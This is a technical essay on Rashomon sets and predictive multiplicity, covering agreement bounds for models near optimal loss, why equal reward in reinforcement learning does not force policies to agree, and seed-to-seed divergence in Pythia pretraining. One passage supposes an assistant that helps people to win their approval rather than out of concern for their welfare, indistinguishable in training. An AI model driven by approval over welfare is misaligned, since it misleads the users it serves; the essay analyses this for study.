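# Does optimization pressure narrow or widen the set of equally rewarded behaviors?

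## What "equally rewarded" and "narrower" mean

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. Many different settings of the weights usually reach about the same score, and the resulting models can behave differently wherever nobody measures them. Whether harder training leaves fewer or more such models depends on what one counts and on what "harder" means.

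### How a model gets its score

Training lowers a loss, which measures error, or raises a reward, which measures success. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats both as a single objective, since any minimization can be turned into a maximization. The more important difference is between the situations a model will meet after release and those on which developers can score it, which are limited to a finite dataset or a simulated environment. The mix of situations in that dataset or environment is the training distribution, and situations unlike that mix are off-distribution.

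Training also involves chance, since the weights usually start at random values and the data arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Changing only the seed generally produces a somewhat different model. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models, classes the seed as an arbitrary choice because developers usually learn its effect only after training.

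Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum, over positions t, of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the log-probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Training aims to maximize this sum and produces a base model. Midtraining often follows. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialized material such as code, mathematics and instructions, mixed with general text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on chosen examples, often pairs of an instruction and a good response.

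In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human feedback from "verifiable" rewards, which suit mathematics and code because a program can check the result.

The training stages usually come in the same order, but they don't have to. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, describes a flagship model that was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and midtrained on about 1.9 trillion. Its developers next ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, merged the five resulting models by combining their weights, and then did a final round of supervised fine-tuning.

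In reinforcement learning, a model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token or, if the answer is treated as a single action, the whole answer. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, score a policy π by its expected return J(π), the average total reward it collects, with later rewards usually counting for less. They note that more than one policy may reach the maximum expected return.

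### The near-optimal set

Long before chatbots, statisticians found that different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001) named this problem after *Rashomon*, a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. In one example, a regression predicts an outcome from five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest, though each implies that a different set of variables matters. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

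The modern definition is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε}.

F is the model class, the set of all models under consideration. It can be as narrow as decision trees of a fixed depth, or it can mix quite different families, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) allows. L(f) is the loss of model f, "best" is the member of F with the lowest loss, and ε is the tolerance. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as a typical tolerance. With a reward J instead of a loss, the inequality reverses, and a policy π belongs to the set if J(π) ≥ J(best) − ε.

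Most of the literature calls R(ε) the Rashomon set; "near-optimal set" means the same thing. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) use "Rashomon" more narrowly, for policies that take identical actions and differ only internally, as when one policy relies mainly on a fuel reading and the other on its position. R(ε) as defined above also includes policies that behave differently.

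Lowering ε can only shrink the set. A model within 1% of the best is also within 3% of it, so R(0.01) lies inside R(0.03). This holds by definition for any data and any training method, so it isn't evidence about the effect of a particular one.

Enlarging F can add members to the set or remove them. If the larger class contains nothing better than the old best model, the threshold stays the same, so every old member remains and new ones can join. If it contains a better model, the threshold becomes stricter and old members can drop out. Some definitions fix the threshold. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure ε from a fixed reference model, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) includes a version with a fixed maximum loss. With a fixed threshold, a larger class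 can add members but never remove any.

### An example with eight inputs

Suppose each input is three binary digits, so there are eight inputs, from 000 to 111. A model answers yes or no to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models, and F contains them all. The developers score the model on six inputs, 000 through 101, but never on 110 or 111.

If models can make at most one error on the six scored inputs, seven patterns of answers pass, one with all six right and six with exactly one wrong. Each can go with any of the four patterns of answers on the two unscored inputs, which gives 7 × 4 = 28 models. If no errors are allowed, only one pattern passes on the scored inputs, which leaves 1 × 4 = 4 models.

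| Errors allowed on the six | Models left | Yes to both unscored inputs | Yes to 110, no to 111 | No to 110, yes to 111 | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 256 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| At most one | 28 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| None | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tightening the score cut the set by a factor of seven, and the four remaining models agree on every input the developers scored. It did not change the mix of answers on the unscored inputs, 110 and 111, where each pattern of answers still accounts for a quarter of the set. The score can't be tightened further because the error is already zero. Scoring a seventh input would cut the four models to two and settle the answer on that input.

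The quarters come from letting F contain every function. If F instead contained only the 16 models that ignore the third digit, 110 and 111 would have to get the same answer. Two of those models would make no errors on the six scored inputs, provided the correct answers there also ignore that digit. Enlarging F to all 256 models would then widen the set of error-free models from two to four by adding the two that give different answers on 110 and 111.

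Enlarging F can also shrink the near-optimal set. Suppose the correct answer is the third digit itself. The original 16 models ignore that digit, so each gets exactly one input wrong in every scored pair, and they all tie for best with three errors. Enlarging F adds four models that make no errors, so at zero tolerance the near-optimal set falls from 16 models to those four.

"Narrower" is ambiguous even when the class and the score are fixed. One can measure the set by its number of members or by their share of the class, which *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) calls the Rashomon ratio. The larger class had four error-free models instead of two, so the set was wider by count, but the ratio fell from 2 in 16 (12.5%) to 4 in 256 (about 1.6%).

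Disagreement among a set's members is a separate quantity from the set's size. A common measure, ambiguity, is the share of inputs on which at least two members differ. In the example, lowering the tolerance from one error to none reduces ambiguity from all eight inputs to two, and the six inputs that are no longer ambiguous are all scored. Removing members from a set can never raise its ambiguity, but it can raise other measures that Ganesh and colleagues list, including the standard deviation of the models' scores. If the smaller of two sets isn't a subset of the larger, even its ambiguity can be higher. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and found that varying the initial weights often gave smaller near-optimal sets whose members disagreed more.

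### Four questions that are easy to confuse

R(ε) is the set of models in the class that could earn the score, within the tolerance ε. It depends on the class, the score and the tolerance, so it is defined even if no one trains a model.

*Which of these models does training reach across runs?* In the eight-input example, a training method that favors simple functions might produce the same error-free model for every seed, even though the other three are also in R(0). Or it might produce each of the four for some seeds. Researchers use the term underspecification when the training setup does not determine which of several equally scored models results, and it shows up as differences between seeds.

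This question and the previous one are hard to separate in practice, because researchers often estimate the near-optimal set by retraining. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, consider it computationally infeasible to identify every member. They describe the most common substitute, which is to train from scratch with new random weights, discard any model outside the tolerance, and repeat until there are enough models. This method misses any model that would fall within the tolerance but that training never finds, so agreement among retrained models is weak evidence that the score permits nothing else.

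*How varied are one model's outputs?* If a model is asked to name a fruit and any correct answer earns full reward, a policy that always answers "apple" does as well as one that spreads its probability over fifty fruits. Training can move a model from the varied policy to the repetitive one, which is called mode collapse, without changing the near-optimal set. Separate runs can also collapse to different answers, one to "apple" and another to "pear". *K2-Horizon* reports a related problem in its smallest model, where a recipe for reinforcement learning on mathematics caused what it calls entropy collapse. The team switched to alternating mathematics with coding.

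*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, reports both that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this similarity is what answers to the same prompt have in common. Some effect survives their stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Any similarity that does exist need not come from the score. Ganesh and colleagues trace much of it to convention, with developers adopting the same popular models and settings without knowing how those affect behavior. Two companies can therefore end up with near-identical models even when the near-optimal set is very large.

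### What "harder" means

Optimization pressure can mean more training steps, a lower tolerated error, a larger model or a weaker penalty for change. A lower tolerance shrinks R(ε) by definition, while a larger model class can shrink or enlarge it. More training steps don't change R(ε), because they only change which model in the class is selected, usually to one with a better score.

The penalty for change is used mostly in reinforcement learning. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. They usually measure the change with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. A weaker KL penalty allows the reward to move the model further from the starting policy.

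*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) concluded that KL distance is an inadequate measure of how much optimization took place. It compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL distance of best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Without a KL penalty, the distance in reinforcement learning grows approximately with the square of the number of steps, and reinforcement learning uses far more distance than best-of-n to achieve its improvement. The number of steps is not a universal measure either, because a run with a higher penalty may need more steps to travel the same distance, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

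Karwowski and colleagues define optimization pressure as e^(−α), where α is the strength of the regularization that keeps the policy from purely seeking reward. Pressure therefore rises as α falls. In one of their two methods, the policy gets a bonus of α times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Raising the pressure shrinks this bonus for variety, so a loss of variety is partly built into the definition. Their other method gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Higher pressure shifts probability away from worse actions, but two actions with exactly equal Q stay equally likely at every setting.

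### Why unscored situations matter for values

Here, a motive is whatever in a model makes it favor actions it expects to lead to a certain outcome. The word implies nothing about experience. Two motives earn the same score if they lead to the same behavior in every scored situation, even if they lead to different behavior in unscored ones like 110 and 111. Maier and colleagues point out that vastly more predictors fit a finite sample than are optimal for the world it came from. They cite a vision model that had learned to associate insects with foliage and could fail when an insect appeared against an unusual background. Similarly, an assistant that helps people because it favors their welfare and one that helps because it favors their approval might answer every training prompt identically. A stricter score removes assistants that sometimes fail to help, but it cannot by itself separate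 these two. That would take either scored situations in which welfare and approval diverge or a tendency in the training process, such as a bias toward simpler functions or a starting policy that already leans toward one motive.

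## How many equally accurate models there are, and when better ones must agree

Most measurements of near-optimal sets come from prediction tasks with a checkable answer, such as whether a released prisoner will reoffend or which object a photograph shows. Researchers often find that equally accurate models disagree about a large share of cases. Theorems also show that models trained on certain losses must agree more closely as they approach the best possible score. These results are compatible because how closely models must agree depends on how far they may fall short of the best score, which loss is used, and which cases the disagreement is averaged over.

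### Four measures of multiplicity

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for a problem in which competing models perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. Their example has 100 cases of four types, 25 of each, which differ in two yes-or-no features. The right answer is yes when exactly one feature is present. The model class contains only linear classifiers, which draw a straight line through the space of cases and answer yes on one side of it. No straight line gets all four types right. The best lines get three right, for an error rate of 25%, and there are four ways to do it:

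| Features present | Right answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Second only | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| First only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Both | no | yes | no | no | no |

The Rashomon ratio is |R(ε)| / |F|. The infinitely many lines here produce only 14 distinct patterns of answers to the four types. Four of those patterns reach the lowest error, so counting patterns instead of lines gives a ratio of 4/14, or about 29%, at zero tolerance.

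Ambiguity here is the share of cases x for which some model h in R(ε) disagrees with a baseline model h₀, so that h(x) ≠ h₀(x). The baseline is usually the model a developer would deploy. If A is the baseline, D disagrees with it on the first type of case, C on the second and B on the other two, so ambiguity is 100%.

Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with another member of the set. In symbols, it is the maximum over h in R(ε) of the share of cases with h(x) ≠ h₀(x). Replacing A with any of its three rivals changes 50 of the 100 answers, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is higher because it counts every case where any rival contradicts the baseline.

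Self-consistency is the chance that two models drawn at random give the same answer to a case. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) introduced it for models that one training procedure produces from different samples of data. If m of K models say yes to case x, then

SC(x) = (m(m − 1) + (K − m)(K − m − 1)) / (K(K − 1)).

In the example, three classifiers give one answer and the fourth gives the other for every case, so three of the six possible pairs agree and self-consistency is 50%. A single differing model affects self-consistency much less than it affects ambiguity. If 99 of 100 models predict yes and one predicts no, the case counts as fully ambiguous, but 98% of pairs agree.

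Accuracy limits how often these models can disagree, because when two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Marx and colleagues use this to show that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance ε. With a 1% error rate and a 1% tolerance, no rival can change more than 3% of the answers. With a 25% error rate and no tolerance, a rival can change up to 50%, as happens in the example.

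Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derive a similar limit for self-consistency. Let μ be K times the models' average error rate, which is the number of models that get a typical case wrong, and let φ be the fractional part of μ. Then average self-consistency is at least

1 − (μ(K − μ) − φ(1 − φ)) / (K(K − 1)/2).

Agreement is lowest when the models spread their mistakes as evenly as possible over the cases, as the four classifiers do. For them, K is 4 and μ is 1, so the formula gives 1 − 3/6, or 50%, and the example is at this limit too. Models whose mistakes overlap agree more often, but the formulas don't determine how much real models' mistakes overlap.

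### Why noisy labels enlarge the set

Many recorded outcomes are partly random. For instance, whether someone commits another crime depends on whether they find work, and clerks sometimes enter the wrong result. Researchers call this label noise. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* cites estimates that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong.

Label noise can let more models into the set by shrinking the differences between their error rates. If chance flips each label with probability ρ, a model with error rate e on the clean labels has an expected error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e on the noisy ones. Suppose the best model has 10% error on clean labels, a rival has 11.5%, and the set includes only models within one percentage point of the best. The rival is excluded. If chance flips 20% of the labels, the expected error rates become 26% and 26.9%, so the rival is included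 even though neither model has changed.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* describes an indirect effect that depends on the choices of the person training the model. Noise raises the variance of the loss, so training error predicts error on new cases less well. The person training the model notices this gap on held-out data and switches to a simpler model class, such as shallower decision trees. Good models make up a larger fraction of the simpler class, because added complexity creates bad models much faster than good ones. Across 19 datasets, this fraction fell as the trees got deeper or the number of features grew.

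A higher ratio need not mean more good models in total, as in the eight-input example. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), however, connects the ratio to the total by treating each good simple model as representing good models in the larger class. On that view, models of very different complexity can belong to the same near-optimal set when the data are noisy.

The more direct evidence comes from an experiment that held the model class fixed. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, drew 25 noisy copies at each noise level, and listed the near-optimal decision trees for each copy. On average, the number of these trees rose with noise, and so did the number of distinct patterns of predictions. The typical disagreement between two patterns also rose in most datasets, but stayed about level in two, probably because their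 labels were already very noisy. The paper's theory proves only that an upper bound on the disagreement rises. The results also concern error rates. Under a loss that penalizes large mistakes severely, a single outlier can largely determine which models are near-optimal, and the set of such models may be small however noisy the data.

Noise also limits how far it makes sense to lower the tolerance ε. Marx and colleagues note that a model slightly worse than the best on the training data may do better in deployment, so they recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best there. A developer can always set ε to zero, but if the labels are noisy, the remaining model may have scored best by luck.

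### How much real models disagree

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity in eight datasets on criminal justice in the United States. They used integer programming, an exact search method, to find linear classifiers that made conflicting predictions. In COMPAS, a well-known dataset on rearrests, the best classifier had an error rate of 32.7% on the training data. Among classifiers within one percentage point of that rate, ambiguity was 44%, meaning that 44% of people could have received the opposite prediction from an almost equally accurate model. Discrepancy was 17%, far below its ceiling of about 66%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

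A second criterion didn't necessarily single out one model. In the COMPAS data, the tie-breaker was to choose the model with the smallest accuracy gap between African-Americans and other groups, but 102 competing models were also within 1% of the best on that criterion.

The amount of disagreement found between models depends heavily on the search method. Marx and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, in which they fitted 1,100 linear models with different penalty settings and compared the good ones. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Exact search had found more than four times as much ambiguity in the same data, so a pool of trained models can miss most of it.

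Singh and Castillo found much milder disagreement in a similar task. They studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Their data cover 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and record whether each person returned to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. They trained scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 features. They required that rehabilitative progress never raise a person's score and searched for models with similar error rates across demographic groups. Repeated searches from ten starting points gave a pool of 78 models at a tolerance of 0.01.

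On 1,881 releases from 2019, two models drawn at random from this pool agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people. If 78 models each had a 35% error rate, roughly that of the study's basic scoring system on the same releases, random pairs could agree as little as about 54% of the time. The models in the pool therefore made many of the same mistakes. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were near the threshold between the two predictions.

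The 78 models still assigned very different points to individual features, so similar predictions came from rather different scoring rules. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have narrowed the set, since earlier studies restricted models only by their error. This is plausible, and would mean that adding criteria to a score can reduce disagreement where a lower tolerance on the old score would not. But they didn't run the same search without the requirements. They also didn't search exhaustively for a model that would flip each person's prediction, and the COMPAS result suggests that such a search would find more conflicts.

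To isolate the contribution of chance, Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the data, only dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), or all three within each pool. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets, with four batch sizes and ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy and ambiguity reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy was about 93% and ambiguity usually stayed below 20%. Any two networks with error rates near 14% can differ on at most about 28% of the photographs, but ambiguity can be higher because it counts a photograph if even one network in the pool disagrees. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity leveled off at moderate tolerances,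 so the additional networks mostly disagreed on photographs where others already did.

Apicella and colleagues also compared networks that gave the same answer to the same input, using several methods that estimate how much each part of the input contributed. The parts rated most important often differed between networks. These methods reveal only imperfectly what happens inside a network, but the result fits the varied scoring rules in the Catalan study. Agreement on answers is weak evidence that two models reach them in the same way.

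### Why averaging limits disagreement

The case for agreement starts from a fact about averages. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, consider two models, f₁ and f₂, that each predict a number. They score a model by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, and they measure disagreement in the same way:

D(f₁, f₂) = average of (f₁(x) − f₂(x))².

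Now imagine a third model that always predicts the midpoint between f₁ and f₂. On any one case, let a and b be the errors of the two models. The midpoint's error is (a + b)/2, and the two predictions differ by a − b. Expanding the squares gives

2a² + 2b² − 4((a + b)/2)² = 2a² + 2b² − (a + b)² = (a − b)².

Averaging over all cases turns this into the midpoint identity:

D(f₁, f₂) = 2(MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2·MSE(midpoint)).

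If both models have an error of 0.20 and their midpoint has an error of 0.19, then D = 2(0.20 + 0.20 − 0.38) = 0.04. If the midpoint also had an error of 0.20, D would be zero and the two models would make the same predictions.

The more f₁ and f₂ disagree, therefore, the more averaging them lowers the error. Some model classes contain the midpoint of any two members, as linear regressions on a fixed set of features do. In such a class, if no model is much better than f₁ and f₂, they can't disagree much. Specifically, two models within ε of the lowest error satisfy D ≤ 4ε. Lowering ε then forces the models to agree more closely, even if the lowest error is high. An unpredictable outcome raises every model's error, including the midpoint's, so it doesn't loosen this bound.

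The four linear classifiers are consistent with this because the midpoint of two of them is not a linear classifier. If yes is 1 and no is 0, each classifier's squared error equals its error rate, 0.25. The midpoint of A and B predicts 0.5 for the 50 cases on which they differ and is right about the rest, so its squared error is 0.125. The identity gives D = 2(0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.5, which matches their disagreement on half of the cases. A majority vote of all four would get every case right, so they were tied for best only because the class was too restricted to contain a better model.

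### Larger models and flat learning curves

Neural networks have the same difficulty as the linear classifiers, since the midpoint of two networks with n internal units is usually not a network with n units. It is, however, a network with at most 2n units, because one can place the two side by side and average their outputs. Let R_n be the lowest error that any network with n units can reach. Eaton and colleagues show that two networks of that size, each within ε of R_n, satisfy

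D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4(R_n − R_2n + ε).

The difference R_n − R_2n is how much the best error would fall if the network size doubled. Where this difference is small, the learning curve is flat, and two well-optimized networks must make similar predictions. For example, if the best error is 0.200 at one size and 0.198 at twice that size, and two networks of the smaller size both have errors within 0.001 of 0.200, then D is at most 0.012.

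The same bound holds for regression trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no splits and then predict a number. Attaching a copy of one tree to every endpoint of another makes a tree twice as deep that can predict the midpoint of the two trees' predictions.

A version of this bound for stacking applies to any type of model. Stacking trains k models separately and then uses linear regression to find the best weighted combination of their predictions. If two developers each stack their own k models, each has, in effect, a random half of the 2k models that a third, larger stack could combine. The expected disagreement between the two developers' stacks is at most 4(R_k − R_2k), where R_k is now the average error after combining k models. Eaton and colleagues also construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit, so 4 is the smallest constant that works in general.

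Gradient boosting, which is widely used for tabular data, builds a model in rounds, each adding a small model that predicts part of the remaining error. The bound on disagreement has a main term proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds, plus a term for imperfect choices of the small models. Optimization pressure here means more rounds, while in the results for trees and networks it means a larger model and a lower tolerated error.

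How much agreement these bounds guarantee depends on the shape of the curve. If errors lie between 0 and 1, doubling the size repeatedly can reduce the error by more than α at most 1/α times, so the curve must flatten to within α by size 2^(1/α). That size is 1,024 for α = 0.1, but 2¹⁰⁰ for α = 0.01, which is too large to be useful in practice.

Eaton and colleagues expect real curves to flatten much sooner, because studies of neural networks find that error falls roughly as a power of size: R_n ≈ R* + c·n^(−γ), where R* is the error that no increase in size removes. The gain from doubling then shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ). They give a typical range for γ of 0.05 to 0.5. Halving the bound takes a model four times as large if γ is 0.5, and about a million times as large if γ is 0.05. The theory predicts that disagreement falls with scale, but the guaranteed fall is extremely slow at the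 low end of that range. The bound allows a lot of disagreement where the curve is steep, as it would be just before a larger model acquires some new ability.

The curve can also be flat when errors are high. Eaton and colleagues describe a case in which nearly all the models available for stacking are useless and one very rare model is perfect. Small stacks will almost never include the perfect model, so they agree with each other even though they all have high errors. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) discuss a practical version of this problem in systems that send doubtful cases to a human expert. They warn that a system that uses disagreement to identify doubtful cases will let through the cases that all the models get wrong.

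### How the guarantees fit the measurements

Even with a small tolerance, models can disagree substantially. When D ≤ 4ε, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a D of 0.04, whose square root is 0.2. Two models that predict the probability of reoffending could therefore differ by 20 percentage points on a typical person while their squared errors are within 0.01 of the best. Limiting the typical difference to 2 points requires a tolerance of 0.0001. Developers can rarely measure error that finely with labels as noisy as those in criminal justice.

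Thresholds add further conflicts, because models that have almost converged on the underlying probabilities can still give the same person opposite decisions. Predictions of 49% and 51% are nearly identical by the measure D, but they fall on opposite sides of a 50% cutoff. Consistent with this, most conflicts in the Catalan study lay near the threshold.

### Using a disagreement to improve a model

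Another argument is that conflicting models can still be improved. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein's *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concerns the probabilities of one-time events, such as a particular person dying within a year. Nobody can observe such a probability, only whether the person dies. But if two models disagree substantially about many people, those people's outcomes can show that at least one model is wrong.

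*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes the resulting algorithm. The algorithm finds a group of cases on which the two models differ, compares their predictions with the actual outcomes in the group, and corrects one model so that it is right on average there. It repeats this with other such groups until the models no longer differ significantly.

Suppose two models forecast loan defaults for 1,000 applicants and differ on 200 of them. For this group, the first predicts an average default rate of 30% and the second predicts 50%. If 42% actually default, adding 12 percentage points to each of the first model's forecasts for the group lowers its mean squared error there by 0.12², or 0.0144, and its error over all 1,000 applicants by about 0.003. Subtracting 8 points from each of the second model's forecasts for the group improves it too, and the two models then agree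 about the group on average. Substantial corrections like these can't continue indefinitely, because each one reduces an error that can't go below zero.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. This is a strong argument against the idea that multiplicity is a permanent feature of a problem, and it holds however the models were trained. But someone has to run the procedure, with enough outcomes in each disputed group to tell a real difference from luck, and ordinary training doesn't compare a model with other models in this way. The procedure may also produce models outside the original class, as averaging did for the linear classifiers, so a developer who has to use a simple scoring system may be unable to adopt the corrections.

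Singh and Castillo instead resolve conflicts between the 78 models by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of them assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. This rule needs no new outcome data, but it chooses between the models based on fairness and doesn't show which one is right.

### What the guarantees assume

The agreement bounds of Eaton and colleagues assume that each model comes within ε of the best error in its class. For neural networks, the class includes every way of connecting n units. Real training adjusts the weights of one chosen design and may stop well short of the best network in the class. The shortfall is hard to measure, and the bound grows by four times the shortfall.

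The loss also has to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at least as steeply as some parabola. If μ is the steepness of that parabola, then

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ (4/μ)(L(f₁) + L(f₂) − 2·L(midpoint)).

Squared error qualifies. The pretraining loss, −log p for an actual next token to which the model gave probability p, doesn't quite fit the definition, because moving probability between two tokens that did not occur leaves the loss unchanged. The same algebra works for the token that did occur, because −log p curves steeply enough at every p. If two language models belong to a class that contains their midpoint, and each has a loss within 0.01 of the best in that class, the probabilities they give to the actual next token would typically differ by at most about 0.28. This extension is a deduction that the paper doesn't prove. It suggests that the argument applies to pretraining in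 a weaker form, with no limit on disagreement about continuations that never occur in the data.

Finally, the agreement bounds and the reconciliation argument apply only to inputs from the distribution on which the models are scored. In the earlier example with eight inputs, the two unscored inputs contribute nothing to D, and there are no outcomes to show which model is wrong about them. Rare inputs contribute very little, so if predictions lie between 0 and 1, two models with a D of 0.0001 can still disagree completely on one input in 10,000.

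*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* finds that models in a near-optimal set remain near-optimal after small shifts in the distribution. These models can still disagree with one another, and the paper recommends keeping a varied set of them because an attack that defeats one may fail against another.

### Why equal reward does not force agreement

Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with an expected reward, which lacks the curvature that the midpoint argument depends on. The reasoning below applies the argument to rewards, which Eaton and colleagues do not do.

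Treat a whole answer as a single action. If p(x) is the probability of prompt x, π(a|x) is the policy's probability of giving answer a, and r(x, a) is the reward, then

J(π) = Σ p(x) π(a|x) r(x, a),

where the sum runs over all prompts and answers. This expression is linear in the policy's probabilities. The midpoint of two policies therefore earns exactly the average of their rewards:

J(midpoint) = (J(π₁) + J(π₂))/2.

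If both policies are the best possible, so is their midpoint. Averaging them never produces a gain, however much they differ, so we can't use the lack of a gain to measure their difference.

In the earlier example, a request to name a fruit has a reward of 1 for any correct answer. One policy always outputs "apple" and another always outputs "pear". Their midpoint outputs each word half of the time, and all three policies earn 1. The squared distance between the first two policies is 2, the largest possible value, but the gain from averaging them is zero. In the general bound, μ is zero, so 4/μ is undefined. Both policies would remain optimal with a lower tolerance, a larger model or more training data.

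Squared error would not score the same two answers equally, because a model forecasting how often people say "apple" does best at one particular number, and its error grows as it moves away from that number. A reward for any acceptable answer does not favor any particular mixture of answers.

For tasks with several steps, the midpoint has to be a policy that flips a coin once at the start and then follows either π₁ or π₂ throughout. Its expected reward is again the average of the two policies' rewards. A policy that flipped a coin at every step could combine the beginning of one good plan with the end of another and earn less.

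A KL penalty restores some curvature. If the training objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, it is strongly concave in the policy's probabilities, the counterpart of strong convexity for maximization. Two policies within ε of the best value then satisfy D ≤ 8ε/β, provided the class contains their midpoint. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, D is at most 0.8. With β = 0.01, the bound is 8, which is uninformative because D cannot exceed 2. At a fixed ε, increasing optimization pressure by weakening the KL penalty therefore loosens the bound, whereas in squared-error prediction, lowering the tolerated error tightens it.

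## Repeated pretraining runs

The bounds on disagreement suggest that two language models close to the lowest possible loss must make similar predictions on text like their training data. Checking this requires training the same model from scratch several times with different seeds. Each repetition takes as much compute as the original run, so researchers have mostly done it with small models. Their results partly confirm the prediction. Runs grow more alike on common text late in training, but only after a period of growing apart. Runs with equal test scores can also differ in their biases, abilities and responses to unusual inputs.

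### Four phases of training

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks five training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models belong to Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints (saved copies) from many points in training. A full run takes 143,000 steps and processes about 2 million tokens per step.

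If two runs give a possible next token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s) after the same preceding text, the KL divergence between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this quantity over pairs of seeds and over a sample of 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They preferred it to a correlation between the runs' predictions, which can mislead. Two untrained models both spread their probability almost evenly, so they are nearly identical, but their tiny random deviations from evenness are uncorrelated.

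The divergence between seeds went through four phases. Until about step 16, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability, and the divergence barely changed. From step 16 to step 256, the models learned how common each token is but mostly ignored the context. Token frequencies are the same for every seed, and the divergence dropped sharply. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context, at first in different ways, and the divergence rose sharply. It then slowly fell again. The larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest mostly stopped reconverging and finished about as far apart as they had started.

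Loss fell throughout, even while the runs' predictions were becoming less alike. For example, suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C and D, and the next token is A half of the time and B the other half. At the start of training, two models each give every token 25%, so each has a loss of 2 bits and the divergence between them is zero. Later, one model gives A 60% and B 20%, the other gives A 20% and B 60%, and both give C and D 10% each. Each model's loss has fallen to about 1.53 bits, but the divergence between them has risen to about 0.63 bits. The lowest possible loss is 1 bit, and a model reaches it only by giving A and B 50% each, so two models that both reach it agree completely. This is consistent with the agreement bounds, which tightly limit the divergence only between models that are already close to the lowest possible loss.

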